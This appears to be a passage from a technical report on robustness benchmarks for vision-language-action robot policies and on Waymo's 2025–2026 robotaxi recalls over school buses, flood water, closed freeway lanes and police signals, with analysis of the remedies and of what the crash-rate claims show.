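Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven VLAs on the same 40 tasks with 22 kinds of change, including altered images, instructions, arm poses and commands. Their results for noise in the gripper's pose look very different from those of LIBERO-RIG:

| Benchmark | Pose noise | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIBERO-RIG | None | 96.6% | 96.9% |
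| LIBERO-RIG | 5 cm and 8°, in the report to the policy | 94.7% | 96.8% |
| LIBERO-MOR | None | 92.5% | 97.0% |
| LIBERO-MOR | 1 cm and 5° | 52.0% | 68.5% |
| LIBERO-MOR | 3 cm and 10° | 24.0% | 48.0% |
| LIBERO-MOR | 5 cm and 15° | 11.5% | 31.0% |

The size of the noise cannot explain the difference, because the noise at LIBERO-MOR's mildest level is smaller in both distance and angle than the noise at LIBERO-RIG's highest level, but does far more harm.

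A more likely explanation is that the noise enters at a different point and also reaches the controller, where it should cause the kind of losses that Cui and colleagues saw in their controller test. Chen and colleagues describe the noise as a change to the policy's input, but they say they inject it into the robot's "state" rather than its "sensor". UniVLA's results also suggest that the noise may reach the controller. It completed 55% of the tasks when zeros replaced all its pose data, but only 11% with 5 cm of pose noise. A policy that can work without pose data should not fail because the data are noisy, unless the noise also disturbs the arm's movement.

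Part of the gap may come from the test procedure. Image compression at a quality setting of 90 out of 100, which is hard to notice by eye, cut π0.5's success from 97.0% to 74.5%, yet the same model scored 93.0% with five extra objects on the table. Such a large loss from slight compression suggests that something else differed between the perturbed and unperturbed runs. Running both benchmarks' noise code on the same model would probably show whether the test procedure contributes to the gap.

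The two benchmarks gave similar results for delay. In LIBERO-MOR, carrying out commands five control steps late reduced the seven models' success rates to 16–45% of their normal levels.

### How much a success rate can tell

In Ma and colleagues' tests, ABot-M0 succeeded in all 500 unperturbed episodes of the Object tasks, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. If each episode independently fails with probability p, the chance of 500 successes is (1 − p)<sup>500</sup>, which is 5% when p is 0.6%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 episodes without a failure.

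Even this calculation understates the uncertainty, because the episodes are not independent. They come from ten tasks, and a policy that grasps a soup can from one starting position will usually grasp it from another. For LIBERO-RIG's average at the middle severity, treating every episode as independent gives a 95% interval of 76.5–76.9%. Allowing for the similarity within each task widens it to 74.2–78.9%. Narrowing that interval would take new tasks, because more episodes of the same ten would help little.

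Both benchmarks also apply one fault at a time, but on a real robot, a knock that moves the camera may bend the wrist bracket too. If two faults each reduce a policy's success rate to 80% of normal and act independently, together they reduce it to 64%. Faults that interact could reduce it further.

The scores do not measure harm either. LIBERO checks only whether the objects end up where the task requires, so a harmless miss counts the same as a smashed bowl. The robustness score for fixed plans has the same limitation. To assess safety, engineers would also need to record collisions, contact forces and dropped objects.

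### Comparisons with real robots

Tests on real robots include the sensor noise, contact forces and delays that simulators only approximate. But as *X2Real* (2026) points out, the number of available robots limits how many tests researchers can run. Several groups have therefore checked whether policies at least rank in the same order in simulation as on real robots.

*PolaRiS* (2025) explains the two usual measures. The Pearson correlation is 1 if real success rates rise in a straight line with simulated ones. Policies that score 40%, 60% and 80% in simulation and 20%, 30% and 40% in reality therefore have a correlation of 1, even though the simulated rates are twice the real ones. The mean maximum rank violation measures how serious the ranking mistakes are. For each policy, it takes the largest gap in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong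 side of it, then averages these gaps over all the policies.

Early checks of whether simulated results match real ones were small. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) recreated one task, putting a carrot on a plate, in simulation and in the real world. Two policies succeeded in both and one failed in both. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for four policies on three tasks. *RoboWorld* (2026), which replaces the simulator with a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show, has the highest agreement. Its scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard of real-robot tests.

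Agreement was weaker in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), which compared five policies' results in an established simulator with published real-robot results. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.60, meaning 8 of the 10 pairs of policies were in the right order. A random order would do at least as well about 12% of the time. Using only test conditions on which a chosen reference succeeded made no clear difference to the rank violation, which was 0.056 instead of 0.064. With so few policies, swapping two in the ranking can change the result a lot. *H2RBench* (2026) had only four methods per task, so it pooled results from all its tasks before calculating correlations.

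These comparisons support using simulation to choose between policies that differ clearly. But they rank policies, not hardware faults, so they do not confirm that on a real arm a moved camera does more harm than a calibration error. Engineers could use software to reproduce some of LIBERO-RIG's faults on a real arm by rotating or scaling the commands, changing the control rate, or adding noise to the reported pose.

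## Waymo's software recalls of 2025 and 2026

A benchmark tests only the faults its designers chose. Robotaxis on public roads also encounter floods, construction zones and police officers directing traffic. Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, recalled its cars in December 2025 over their behaviour at school buses, and between May and November 2026 over their behaviour in all three of these situations.

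US law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and correct it. Waymo owns its robotaxis, so it makes the corrections itself, by changing the driving software or limiting where and when the cars drive.

| Reported | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Set off again while a school bus was still signalling them to stop | Software update, finished in November 2025; NHTSA is reviewing whether it was adequate |
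| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flood water on faster roads | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy still in development at the time of the report |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones | Software update, finished in June; more cars entered closed lanes from October |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No driverless freeway trips for now; final remedy in development |
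| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update, finished on 6 November |

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the same latest count for both November recalls, and that count appears to be the whole fleet.

### Setting off too early at school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, so they had evidently detected the bus, but some then drove on too soon. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. An older feature that moves the car out of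 the way of such vehicles then made it drive on.

As in the Uber crash, a wrong prediction led to a wrong plan. Waymo said the older feature had not caused this behaviour before the predictions changed. Testing the feature and the predictions separately could therefore have missed the problem.

In the first known case, on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a school bus whose stop arm was still out. Waymo found the cause in October and updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

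Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the update. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passings, five of them after Waymo had told the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin, including two on 12 and 14 January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy worked, into 2,895 cars. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update.

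That does not show that the update had no effect, because the period after it was much longer. If cars passed 20 buses in the two months before the update, and the update halved the rate to five a month, they would still pass 40 more over eight months of school, or two-thirds of the total. A growing fleet would increase the later number further.

Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Citations miss some incidents, since the first known case did not lead to one. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the incident rate before and after the update.

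### Slowing down for flood water

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car without passengers reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on faster roads.

The detection was uncertain but enough to make the car slow down, so the failure was also in how the car responded. Better detection might have prevented it, but so might a rule for what the car should do while the depth is unknown.

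Let p be the probability that the water is impassable. If entering impassable water costs c<sub>flood</sub> and stopping costs c<sub>stop</sub>, stopping is better whenever

p > c<sub>stop</sub> / c<sub>flood</sub>

If the penalty is 1 point for stopping and 50 for entering deep water, the car should stop once p exceeds 2%. If traffic from behind makes stopping riskier and raises its penalty to 5 points, the threshold rises to 10%. The higher threshold may be why the defect affected only faster roads, but Waymo does not give a reason.

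Slowing down is a good response to many uncertain hazards because it makes a collision less severe. It helps less with deep water, which can make a car lose control even at low speed. In the first example, if driving slowly halves the expected damage, the car should still stop once p exceeds 4%.

Slowing also lets the car take a closer look before it has to decide. But if the depth is still unclear at the last point where the car can stop, it has to stop there.

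On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to restrict driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. In May, NHTSA told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the final remedy.

### Missed signs in Phoenix and traffic cones in the Bay Area

Waymo's filing on construction zones, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), covers two groups of events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs marking a freeway ramp as closed and into construction zones. The cars did not recognise the signs.

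The road authorities had planned these closures in advance. A map that still shows a closed ramp as open contains a model error, which affects every car that uses the map. A car can correct the error only by recognising signs, cones or barriers on the road. In Phoenix, an updated map could have kept the cars off the ramps even if they missed the signs.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo attributes this to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. It does not say how many cars had each problem, or whether some had both.

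The two problems can combine in a simple planner that adds up penalties for each possible path and chooses the path with the lowest total. Suppose the penalty for entering a possibly closed lane is 100 points times the probability that it is closed. Staying in the open lane adds 8 points because another car is merging into it.

| Probability that the lane is closed | Penalty for a closed lane | Expected cost of entering it | Choice |
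| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 100 | 5 | Drive between the cones |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | Stay in the open lane |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | Stay in the open lane |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.1 | Drive into the closed lane |

Either better recognition or a higher penalty corrects the first choice, so an outside observer could not tell which of the two was wrong. The last row resembles Phoenix, where the cars missed the signs. Changing the penalty hardly helps in that case because the planner has almost no evidence of a closure.

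A higher penalty also makes false alarms more harmful. If a stray cone beside an open lane produces a 1% probability of closure, a penalty of 1,000 adds 10 points. The planner would then avoid the open lane, even if the alternative carried an 8-point risk from a merging car. This example is much simpler than Waymo's software, whose penalties and probabilities are not public.

One passenger's account fits the explanation that other hazards played a part. Elliot Slade, who was in one of the Bay Area cars, told reporters that it started "freaking out" near where several lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026).

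The events also came in clusters, with five on one day and seven on another. Cars with the same software and map are likely to make the same mistake at the same place, so the events were probably not independent. The shared software also lets Waymo close a road to all the other cars if it notices the first wrong entry quickly enough.

### The June update and the November ban

Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips after the May events. It began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway service from 25 June and had updated all driverless cars by 29 June. The update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones, give those zones more weight against other hazards and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and made more remote assistance possible.

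Between 1 October and 6 November, eight more incidents involved closed freeway lanes. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Rivers reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its path.

Part of the June update improved how the car responded to emergency vehicles when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Police can also hold back traffic outside construction zones, so the improvement may not have applied on Interstate 280.

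Waymo made another change on 6 November so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed for construction and marked with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Cones had also marked the closed lanes in May, so the June update had not solved the problem, although it may have made such entries rarer.

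On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV noted the latest incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrections.

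Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere and filed the two November recalls on the 19th. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. The new recall covers Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth.

The other November recall came after a collision. A Waymo car was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). An officer's directions still apply when the officer is briefly out of sight. The software may have treated them as ended, but this is not clear from the public accounts.

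### Remedies as safety margins

Waymo's remedies depend on different information, so they fail in different situations.

| Remedy | Recalls | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep cars off certain roads, always or in certain weather | Floods, closed lanes | Lost trips, and hazards outside the restricted times and places |
| Update the map | Floods, construction zones | Changes that nobody has reported yet |
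| Slow down when the car may be in a construction zone | Construction zones | No effect if the car misses every sign of the zone |
| Provide more remote assistance | Construction zones | A person may respond too late |
| Change which rule or hazard has priority | School buses, construction zones | New errors when the car gives too much weight to the other risk |

Restricting where and when cars drive works even if their sensors or planner would fail, and Waymo can do it within hours, as it did after the flood. The restriction adds a safety margin, like extra distance from an obstacle. Avoiding every road with a small chance of flooding is safer than avoiding only the worst ones, but it also keeps cars off many dry roads. Weather limits would still not keep cars away from a street flooded by a burst water main on a sunny day.

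Keeping cars off all freeways prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes, but the risk returns when freeway service resumes unless the software has improved. Waymo had restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix events and again after the Bay Area events, and both times its cars later entered closed lanes again.

Map updates work best for planned closures. If construction is due to start at 9 pm but the crew may be early, Waymo could close the lane on its map from 8 pm. The extra hour provides a safety margin, but cars would have to take detours during that hour. Advance updates can't cover cases where police suddenly hold back traffic.

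Lower speed gives the car more time to react to cones, workers and parked equipment. But if the freeway is open after all, a slow car may be a hazard to the traffic behind it.

Waymo describes the added remote assistance as help for a car that has already entered a construction zone, so it does not keep cars out. At 35 mph, a car covers about 156 m during a ten-second wait for an answer. Slowing or stopping first would make the wait safer, provided the car does not stop somewhere dangerous.

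Waymo can change the car's priorities without giving up any trips, but the change can cause problems in other situations. A car that always stays stopped for a school bus may block an ambulance, which is the kind of problem the older feature was meant to avoid. Waymo would have to test the new priorities with both school buses and ambulances.

### Low crash rates and repeated failures

Waymo claims that, over the distance its cars have driven without a human at the wheel, they have had 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. When it announced the school-bus recall, Waymo also claimed twelve times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

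If the figures are right, they are strong evidence that Waymo's cars prevent many injuries when they replace human drivers on the same trips. Waymo made the comparison itself and calls its human benchmarks statistically comparable, but the result depends on matching those trips fairly. Waymo keeps its cars off some roads when floods are likely, while many people drive through the same weather. Unless the human figures also leave out such trips, part of the difference comes from where and when the cars drive.

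Waymo operates in 15 metropolitan areas but had offered freeway trips in only five of them. An average over all its driving is therefore weak evidence of how it drives on freeways, and even weaker evidence of how it drives in freeway construction zones.

A fleet can have a low average crash rate and still be at high risk in one situation. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over a certain distance, one of them in a construction zone, and robotaxis covering the same distance on the same mix of roads have five, three of them in construction zones. The robotaxis would have 95% fewer serious crashes overall but three times as many in construction zones.

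Crash rates also leave out dangerous mistakes that do not end in a collision. None of the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November counts toward the crash rate, although a worker could have been standing in any of those lanes. Human drivers also enter closed lanes and pass stopped school buses, so a fair comparison would count these mistakes for both human drivers and Waymo's cars.

The DMV demands evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. A low crash rate on city streets would not provide that evidence.

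### What Waymo left out of its filings

Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in its filings on school buses, floods and construction zones. It explains the school-bus error elsewhere in that filing, but in its account of the flood it does not state why the car did not stop, how deep the water was or what happened to the car afterwards.

Waymo does not give the cars' speeds in the construction zones or their distance from workers. It lists what the June update contains but gives no test results. The school-bus filing mentions "successful validation" but does not describe the tests. Waymo's safety board also considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the filing does not include those rates.

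The most important missing number is how often the cars met a closed lane and handled it correctly. The 11 incidents happened over 40 days. If the fleet met 100 closures a day, about one encounter in 360 went wrong, and if it met 5,000 a day, about one in 18,000 did. With the same numbers for April and May, researchers could estimate how much the June update helped.
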